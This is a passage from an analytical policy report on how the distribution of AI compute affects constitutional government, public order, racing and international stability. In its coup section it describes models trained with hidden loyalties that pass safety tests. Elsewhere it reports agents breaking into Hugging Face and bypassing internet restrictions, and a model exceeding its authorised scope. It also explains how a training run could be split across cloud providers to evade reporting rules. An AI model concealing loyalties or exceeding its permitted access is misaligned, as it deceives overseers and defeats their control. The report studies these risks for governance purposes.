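The size and visibility of large clusters help make compute easy to govern, but they matter less if developers can train a model in many places at once. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one developer links several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many independent contributors pool their chips over the ordinary internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

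Both approaches usually give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data. The sites train separately for a while and then combine their changes. Normally they would have to combine changes constantly over very fast connections, but newer algorithms cut communication by a factor of up to 500.

Linked clusters mostly help companies that already have many chips. By mid-2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, and it is easier to find that much power at several sites than at one. Volunteers are working at a very different scale. The largest models that start-ups had trained from scratch over the internet by then had about 10 billion parameters. One of them, INTELLECT-1, learned from about a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

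6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

which is about 8,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. These models also did worse on tests than others of their size.

Volunteers could pool a large amount of compute. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. A hundred days at that speed comes to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than was needed to train DeepSeek-V3. But AI training is much harder to split into separate jobs than protein simulation, so the compute volunteers could usefully apply to it would be much lower.

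Memory is another obstacle, because a home computer can't hold a large model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to divide the model into blocks so that each worker trains only one. In the best run, which trained a small text model on a single computer, the prediction error was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. Training over the public internet reduced the error only to 1.81. In simulations, the results were much worse when fewer than about 60% of the workers' updates arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa work for the start-up that is developing the method, and nobody has yet shown that it works for a large model.

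Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique that volunteers invent. They worry more that a developer could evade reporting rules by dividing a training run among several cloud companies, so that each one sees a job too small to report. A cloud company might notice regular bursts of traffic between its chips and another company's, but the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 combined their work only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could make the intervals longer. To recognise the pieces as one run, the cloud companies would probably have to share information about their customers.

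## Why concentrated compute could endanger constitutional government

A government and its opponents may soon have access to much the same models, but how much work each can get from them depends on how many chips they control. Some writers fear that this difference endangers constitutional government, in which the law limits the rulers, and courts, legislatures and voters can enforce the limits. Their argument concerns AI labour, or work that AI systems do in place of people:

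1. Whoever controls most of the compute commands most of the AI labour.
2. AI labour can replace soldiers, officials and workers.
3. Rulers keep within limits partly because they need those people, who might refuse to cooperate.
4. Concentrated control of compute therefore weakens the limits on whoever has it.

If its premises are true, the argument shows only that one of several restraints becomes weaker. It does not imply that anyone will try to seize power. The argument applies to the head of a company as much as to a head of government.

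### How chips become labour

Large undertakings have always needed large staffs. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, mentions the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone planning something on that scale has to recruit people and convince them that the work is acceptable. With AI labour, the planner mainly needs chips. If sixteen H100 chips can work on 200 tasks at once, as in the earlier example of the opposition party, then 130,000 simultaneous tasks need

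130,000 × (16 / 200) = 10,400

chips. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre, has the equivalent of about 300,000.

A company could therefore match the size of a very large staff with a small part of one data centre. The concentration of compute matters more for whether anyone else has enough AI labour to notice and resist what the company is doing.

Chips are also useless for this purpose without a model. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's access to the chips in Indiana, Amazon would have to run its own model or an open-weight one on them. A government that could give orders to both companies would have the chips and Anthropic's better model.

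### What AI cannot yet replace

Present systems come closest to replacing officials, because much of officials' work is reading files and drafting decisions. But these systems still need a lot of human help. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. A ministry with such systems could dismiss many of its staff, but it would have to keep the people who intervene, and they could object to what they saw.

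A usurper would also need AI systems that follow orders. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of AI systems turning on their users may deter some people from using them to try to seize power.

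Soldiers and police are much harder to replace with AI. They occupy buildings, make arrests and guard prisoners, and a data centre can't do those things without many capable robots. Small military drones can already attack targets, but they can't make arrests, and controlling large computing clusters gives a person or group little control over those drones.

Forecasts of when AI could do everything people do are not much help. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. The same researchers put the date for automating every occupation at 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

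A ruler may need AI to replace only some of the people he relies on. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, and much of their work was listening, reading and keeping files. Current AI systems can do a good deal of that. A ruler who used them to find strike organisers early might need far fewer police to make the arrests.

### Why rulers need other people

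A court can order a president to release a prisoner, but the order takes effect only if officials carry it out. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish the small coalition around a leader from the wider population. The coalition's members can remove the leader. In a government, they include military commanders, intelligence chiefs and senior officials; in a company, they include the board and senior executives. Ordinary people have leverage because leaders need their work, spending and military service. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could take over the coalition's role, while wider automation could make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary.

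History gives this premise some support, though a refusal restrains a ruler only if enough other people refuse too. In August 1991, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing in 1989, his superiors found other commanders, and the army entered the city.

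Some coups have succeeded with few active supporters. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. AI could reduce the number of supporters needed even further, perhaps to almost none, but the plotters would still have to keep the rest of the army from intervening.

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that they rarely become dictatorships. Their leaders also face elections, rival parties and a strong expectation that losers will leave office. These restraints depend on people to count votes and carry out court orders, so widespread automation could eventually weaken them too, even though they don't come directly from a leader's need for labour.

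### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. The most visible is to build systems loyal to one leader. An army might gradually replace soldiers with AI systems trained to follow the president's orders, even unlawful ones. Each purchase may look like ordinary modernisation, and fear of a foreign rival may speed up the process. After enough purchases, the officers who might have refused an order to arrest the legislature would no longer command much of the army.

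Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly while it behaves normally in tests, and this hidden loyalty would be harder to discover. If the government then bought the model for the army or civil service, he could gain influence over that institution. The loyalty could also pass to later models if developers used this one to help build them. 80,000 Hours expects detection to be hardest when one company is far ahead and few people have access to its systems. Buying from several independent developers would lower the risk, since a single plotter could corrupt only some of the army's systems.

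Plotters with exclusive access to AI systems would use them to plan the takeover, break into computer networks or persuade wavering officials, without having to corrupt anything. 80,000 Hours considers an attack that disables many military AI systems at once or turns them against the government. Such an attack would be much more dangerous once armies depend on AI.

Developers already restrict access to some capabilities, for good reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. If OpenAI had released the full capabilities to everyone, criminals could have used them against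 hospitals and banks. But the restriction also left OpenAI and the testers it selected with a tool that others lacked.

Whoever chooses Astra's testers has some power over who can attack computer networks and who can prepare to defend them. This is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI plans to misuse Astra, and the company has said it intends to widen access. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. Each additional party makes it harder for the others to misuse the capabilities secretly, but also adds a place they could be stolen from.

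### When oil pays for the government

A government with enough oil income can need its citizens less, even without automation. Political scientists call a government that lives largely on such income a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's widely accepted definition, in which foreigners pay the money, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it.

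Oil money might protect a ruler by letting the government keep taxes low, since people who pay little tax may ask fewer questions about how officials spend public money. The government can also use oil money to buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, or pay for stronger security forces. Ross adds that growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialised work that give people bargaining power.

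Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on conditions five years earlier:

democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log(income) + other factors

Here oil and minerals mean a country's exports of fuel and of other ores and metals, each as a percentage of GDP. The other factors include the country's earlier democracy score, its religion and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035, so a country whose fuel exports equalled 45% of GDP, roughly Kuwait's level, would score about one and a half points lower. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm goods, which employ more people and bring governments less unearned income, had no such effect.

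Ross's evidence on why oil has this effect is weaker. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he added the share of government revenue from taxes to the calculation, by 7% when he added government spending, and by 6% when he added military spending. Much of the effect remained unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he allowed two or three years, instead of one, for taxes to have an effect.

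A larger objection is that oil states differ from other countries in many lasting ways that Ross's variables may miss. A test with "fixed effects" addresses this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was not significant in such a test. Haber and Menaldo raised the same objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and used much longer historical series to follow countries from before they relied on resources. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests suggested it made them more democratic. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on three measures of democracy and civil rights.

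Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the long time series mix two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and its profits, and Andersen and Ross find that oil hindered democracy only after that change. If they are right, who receives the money matters more than how much oil a country has. It is still reasonable to think that oil income helps some autocrats stay in power, but the dispute does not leave support for a general law that resources destroy democracy.

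### Would AI income have the same effect?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument. They expect that once companies and governments earn their income from AI rather than from people's work, they will have less reason to invest in people.

Suppose a government spends $50 billion on schools, and the better-educated workers later pay $60 billion more in tax. The government gains $10 billion. If automation cuts the extra tax to a quarter, or $15 billion, the government loses $35 billion and would need a reason other than tax revenue to fund the schools.

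Elections can give a state a reason to keep protecting people who have lost most of their economic value to it. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions, partly because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine's argument therefore needs the further claim that elections themselves will weaken. 80,000 Hours suggests that events might move too fast for voters to influence them, or that lobbying and false information might distort the vote.

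As with oil, a small workforce could produce a great deal of income from AI. But oil exporters sell to foreigners, while AI companies also have many customers at home, who will buy less if their incomes collapse. AI income goes to private companies, which makes it more like oil income before governments took over the industry. Taxes on AI companies' profits would count among the revenues that Ross associates with more democracy. But if a few companies paid most of the tax, the bargaining power that comes from paying it would belong to them rather than to citizens.

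The danger should also depend on a country's wealth. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if the average income is $8,000. He notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. Most AI compute is in the United States, so on this evidence the danger there should be small.

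The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect, though. An oil state can neglect its citizens' schools, but it still needs people to serve in its army and run its ministries. AI could provide a government with revenue and also do much of that work. No oil state has been in that position, so history can't show whether strong institutions would survive it.

### How market power becomes political power

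A company can weaken democratic control without a coup. Akimitsu summarises an argument by Zingales (2017) that a dominant firm can afford to seek political power and has good reason to, because it can then use that power to protect its dominance.

A monopolist can have a stronger motive to seek a law that keeps rivals out than a rival has to oppose it. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year without competitors, but it and a rival would each make $40 billion if the rival entered the market. A law that keeps the rival out is worth $60 billion a year to the company, while defeating the law is worth only $40 billion to the rival, so the company can outspend the rival and still profit. Customers may lose more than either company gains, but each customer loses only a little and has less reason to fight the law.

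An AI company might seek government contracts, faster permits for power stations, or safety rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. If it succeeded, it would make more money and could buy more compute. The company could also use its compute directly to influence politics. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI campaign that studies each member of Congress and makes each one a different offer, or AI advisers that subtly favour the company that built them.

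The loop's current strength depends on where the profits are. Akimitsu puts the concentration index for the use of frontier models near 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal-sized providers, so a developer that raises its prices can still lose customers. Chip design is much more concentrated, but the leading chip designer doesn't run the most widely used models, so the company with the most market power doesn't currently command the most AI labour. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that a high market share doesn't prove market power, because it may come from efficiency.

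### One company, five rivals, or one government

The dangers depend on who can command the compute. The table compares three arrangements, using the five leading developers' shares of their combined compute at the end of 2025.

| Arrangement | Who could misuse the compute | Who else would have comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its leaders, with all of it | Nobody |
| Five rivals | The leaders of any one, with 10% to 28% | The other four |
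| Five rivals whom one government can command | The head of government, with all of it if every company complies | Nobody, if every company complies |

Competition among five companies doesn't remove the danger. Five sets of leaders, rather than one, might abuse their position, and the two largest companies have just over half of the group's compute. But a plotter at any one company has to worry about the other four, which have the skill to detect the plot and a commercial reason to expose it.

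If a government can command all five, the rivalry helps only when some of them refuse. Suppose a president gives the companies an unlawful order, needs any two of them to comply, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

At least four would have to refuse to stop the president, and the chance of that is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.03

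The public would probably hear about the order, but the companies would almost certainly not stop it by themselves. In practice their decisions wouldn't be independent, because one company's refusal might encourage the others and a threat of prison might frighten them all. Stead and Hobbs describe a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of such conflicts.

80,000 Hours points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for company executives to seize power but may help government officials who want to do so. A legislature could require the companies to report to several bodies, including the courts and the legislature itself, so that the executive branch doesn't control all the information or have the sole power to intervene.

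### Electricity, staff, courts and police

The owners of compute also depend on people outside their control. A large data centre needs constant electricity, and the grid operator can disconnect it. Akimitsu notes that grids are already struggling to connect new supply for data centres quickly, so the owner couldn't easily get power elsewhere. Technicians have to replace broken equipment, and engineers hold the passwords and can report what they see. Courts enforce the company's contracts and its ownership of the chips. If a chief executive tried to use AI to defy a court, the police could enter the building and switch the machines off.

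This is a strong reply to the fear that a company will soon overthrow a government. It is much weaker when the threat is a president who already commands the police and can pressure the power company. Such a president is still restrained by having to depend on judges, officers and technicians, but AI labour might replace them.

The protection against companies also lasts only as long as their work needs people. A company that generated its own electricity, repaired its servers with robots and guarded its gates with armed drones would have much less to fear from the grid operator or the police. Building this would take years, and the government would have many chances to notice and stop it. If the government were building the same things for itself, its own officials, the courts and the legislature would have to stop it while it still needed their cooperation.

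## Why dispersed compute could endanger public order

Police can enter one company's data centre and switch it off. Their job would be much harder if thousands of people each had enough compute to do serious harm, because they would first have to find out which of them meant to do it. Dispersal could also push competing developers to neglect safety and make an agreement to slow down harder to reach and enforce.

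### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Soon any science student could have destroyed a city. Governments might have banned glass and raided homes to find it, but many cities would probably still have been destroyed. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

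His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

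1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

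Because motives vary, the number of people with a dangerous capability matters a great deal. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using it to cause mass harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 0.5% for five holders, 63% for a thousand and over 99.9% for ten thousand. The one in a thousand is invented, but any fixed chance above zero gives near-certainty if there are enough holders.

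Dispersed compute could cause harm even if none of its holders is malicious. Bostrom also describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which a foolish decision becomes likely because many people can each make it alone. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

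It is less clear how much a government would gain by concentrating compute. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. Halving the number of people with access to a dangerous capability should help about as little. Restricting access to a handful of organisations would help far more, but controlling chips can achieve that only for capabilities that need a lot of compute, unlike the simulated network attack that cost about $46 with an open-weight model.

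Another option is to sell a service instead of the equipment. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Similarly, a developer that runs its model only in data centres it rents or owns can watch for misuse and ban a customer.

### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals so well that almost no serious plot succeeds, and creating strong global governance. He thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would do little if a single remaining plotter could destroy a civilisation. A general solution would therefore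 need both such policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers would watch anything suspicious and could send the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of world GDP.

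Such a system could itself endanger political order. Bostrom accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a system that governments build but leave mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before anyone could operate it. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

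The objection is even stronger when the government is policing a capability that depends on compute. Interpreting constant recordings of everyone would take an enormous amount of inference, which the government would control. The government would then acquire, while trying to protect the public from dispersed AI, the kind of concentrated AI labour that could free it from constitutional limits.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, little of the case for the Panopticon remains.

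### Defenders gain from access too

Wide access also helps people trying to prevent harm. In a note, Bostrom mentions the arguments that openness lets more people work on countermeasures and that a government is hard to hold to account when it uses secret information to justify harsh measures.

This reply is most convincing for software. A hospital can search its systems for flaws with the same model an attacker would use, and once the software's maker fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected from it. The reply is least convincing for biological weapons. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", or investing heavily in protective technology, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. An attacker might need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders would have to develop a vaccine and get it to billions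 of people.

Even for software, it matters who gets access first. If attackers and defenders receive a new model on the same day, the attackers can start attacking before a hospital, for example, has installed any updates. A developer can give defenders a head start only if it controls the model for a while, so the best policy may be to restrict access at first and widen it later.

### A model of the race

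*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine whether competition would make AI developers careless. Each of n teams has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

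Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill usually matter more than any advantage a team gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

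s × e / μ = 1 / n

which gives s = μ / (e × n). If the result is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

Take μ = 1 and e = 0.5. With two teams, s = 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, s = 1 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the risk is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. At the same level of enmity, these give the following risks of disaster:

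| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

At μ = 1, extra teams make a disaster more likely regardless of what the teams know. At μ = 5, five teams are safer than two if each knows only its own skill, because only the weaker teams then cut their precautions, and the best of five is rarely weak. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8.

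If the teams know everyone's skill, more teams always mean more risk. Adding teams tends to bring the second team closer to the first, and the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 is enough for full precautions. Concentrated compute could therefore make the race safer if it gave one developer a large lead.

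Teams can also lower the risk without merging, by reducing the enmity between them. When nobody knows anyone's skill, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

The model shows the direction of these factors' effects, but the percentages depend on values of μ and e that nobody has measured. It also assumes one finish line and teams with similar prospects. A university with a hundred chips has almost no chance of winning, so giving it more chips would hardly affect the race, though it might add to the risk of misuse. The model also leaves out what a successful winner does next, so it would count as a success even a case where the winner used a perfectly safe AI to overthrow the government.

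In most of these examples, the teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's skill. This seems to be a reason not to let developers monitor one another. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real developers might. Each would then need to know whether the others were keeping their promises, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

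### Pauses and promises in 2026

An agreement to slow AI development is easier to keep among a few developers than among many. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77% for five developers and 8% for fifty. A few developers with very large clusters are also easier to watch.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because those tools did not yet exist.

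OpenAI has twice paused some training unilaterally. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It paused training again in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own controls, so they are weak evidence that a developer would let its rivals gain on it before anything went wrong.

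On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers, which rarely agree, all endorsed the idea within nine hours. It is hard to imagine fifty companies all agreeing that quickly. But endorsing it required no sacrifice that day, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting it into practice would be harder.

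The companies kept releasing models that autumn. Anthropic released two on 9 November. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is a repost and not a strong source.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than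 a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it could lose half its lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research, which is continuing, to make up for some of the delay.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates and alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The critic still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned the delay in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The companies that own Anthropic's rented chips are probably better placed than the public to notice when a very large training run starts. With so few owners, an inspector would know whom to ask, but one of them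 is Google, which competes with Anthropic.

Anthropic has also stopped using each new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He argues that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. He also proposes "embedded" evaluators, independent experts with the same access as employees, who could check whether a company keeps its promises.

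A law that bound every American developer would keep their ranking roughly the same, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei estimates to be six to twelve months behind. If the wait for each generation of models delayed the American frontier by its full length, a six-month lead would last two or three generations and a twelve-month lead four to six. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since developers could do other useful work while they waited. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

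An agreement among a few companies can also harm everyone outside it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Both men have a point, because a few companies can agree more easily than many, whether on a safety rule or on a rule that keeps out competitors.

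The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The auditors might later help verify a slowdown, but the companies can meet both deadlines without slowing down.

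### Should there be one project?

If having fewer developers reduces racing and makes agreement easier, governments might merge them into one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt this would help as much as it seems. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

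Amodei describes one way this competition can work. When Anthropic recruits someone because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this effect but points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have such influence, which gives other companies a reason to go faster.

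Pooling Western compute would have an uncertain effect on competition with China. It might extend the American lead and leave more time for precautions, but it might also lead China to merge its own projects while a large bureaucracy slowed the American one. In the racing model, a Western merger still lowers the risk of disaster in some cases where it increases enmity. Suppose five Western teams and one Chinese team are racing, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1 / (0.5 × 6), or 67%. If the Western teams merged and enmity then doubled to 1, the risk would be 1 − 1 / (1 × 2), or 50%.

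A single project might also be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to protect and probably better access to the government's own security services. But its model weights would be more valuable to a thief, so foreign agencies might attack sooner and with more effort. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not experts on this.

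Their main objection to a single project is that it would have no Western rivals to expose misconduct or a hidden loyalty. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, leaving everyone else with weaker AI to protect their own interests. A president has limited time and attention, so one project would probably work more closely with the government than any of several companies could.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with little confidence, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Their judgement depends partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from AI escaping human control is below 10%, and they say a higher estimate could change the balance. Yet Barnett and Scher, who are much more worried about losing control, rate that risk as high under a US national project as under lightly regulated private industry. A merger would end the domestic race, but the project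 would still be racing against other countries.

Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A central project could train the basic models and test their safety, then let many companies adapt them and sell access. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At the growth rates assumed earlier in this report, a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress, so rivals could stay within a year of the leader.

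Such rules are hard to enforce on a powerful project. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its competitors. A monopoly doesn't face that pressure, so it loses nothing by breaking a rule about access unless someone enforces the rule. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that seems strong enough to restrain a single project once it is very powerful.

Several governments could share the project so that none controlled it alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines that idea in a set of unfinished papers. One of them, *AGI and World Government*, considers the possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first successful project becomes a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. The founding governments would have to settle, while they still could, who had the power to overrule the project.

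## How the distribution of compute affects peace between states

Governments that won't share one AI project must judge whether each other's compute threatens them. Peace between them depends largely on what each expects to gain by fighting. Scholars of international relations disagree about which distribution of power makes fighting least attractive. Their theories predate modern AI, but each implies something about who should hold compute.

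### One dominant state or two equals

Political scientists call the idea that a dominant state keeps order "hegemonic stability". The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump was so deep and long because no country steadied the world economy. Britain could no longer afford to keep its market open in bad times and lend to countries in trouble, and the United States could but refused. Robert Gilpin made a related argument about security in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), that a dominant state sets the rules and enforces them for as long as it can bear the cost. Eventually other states grow faster, and Gilpin thought a great war had usually decided who would set the rules next.

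The United States is the obvious candidate for this role because it has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute on its territory. On Kindleberger's view, it would also have to keep supplying other countries in a crisis, when it would most want the chips for itself. On Gilpin's view, the danger of war grows as a rival catches up.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states can't rely on a stronger state's goodwill, so they arm or form alliances against it. He thought a world with two great powers was the most stable, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends much on allies. If he is right, the American share of compute is a source of tension, and China will build its own chips even if it can buy foreign ones.

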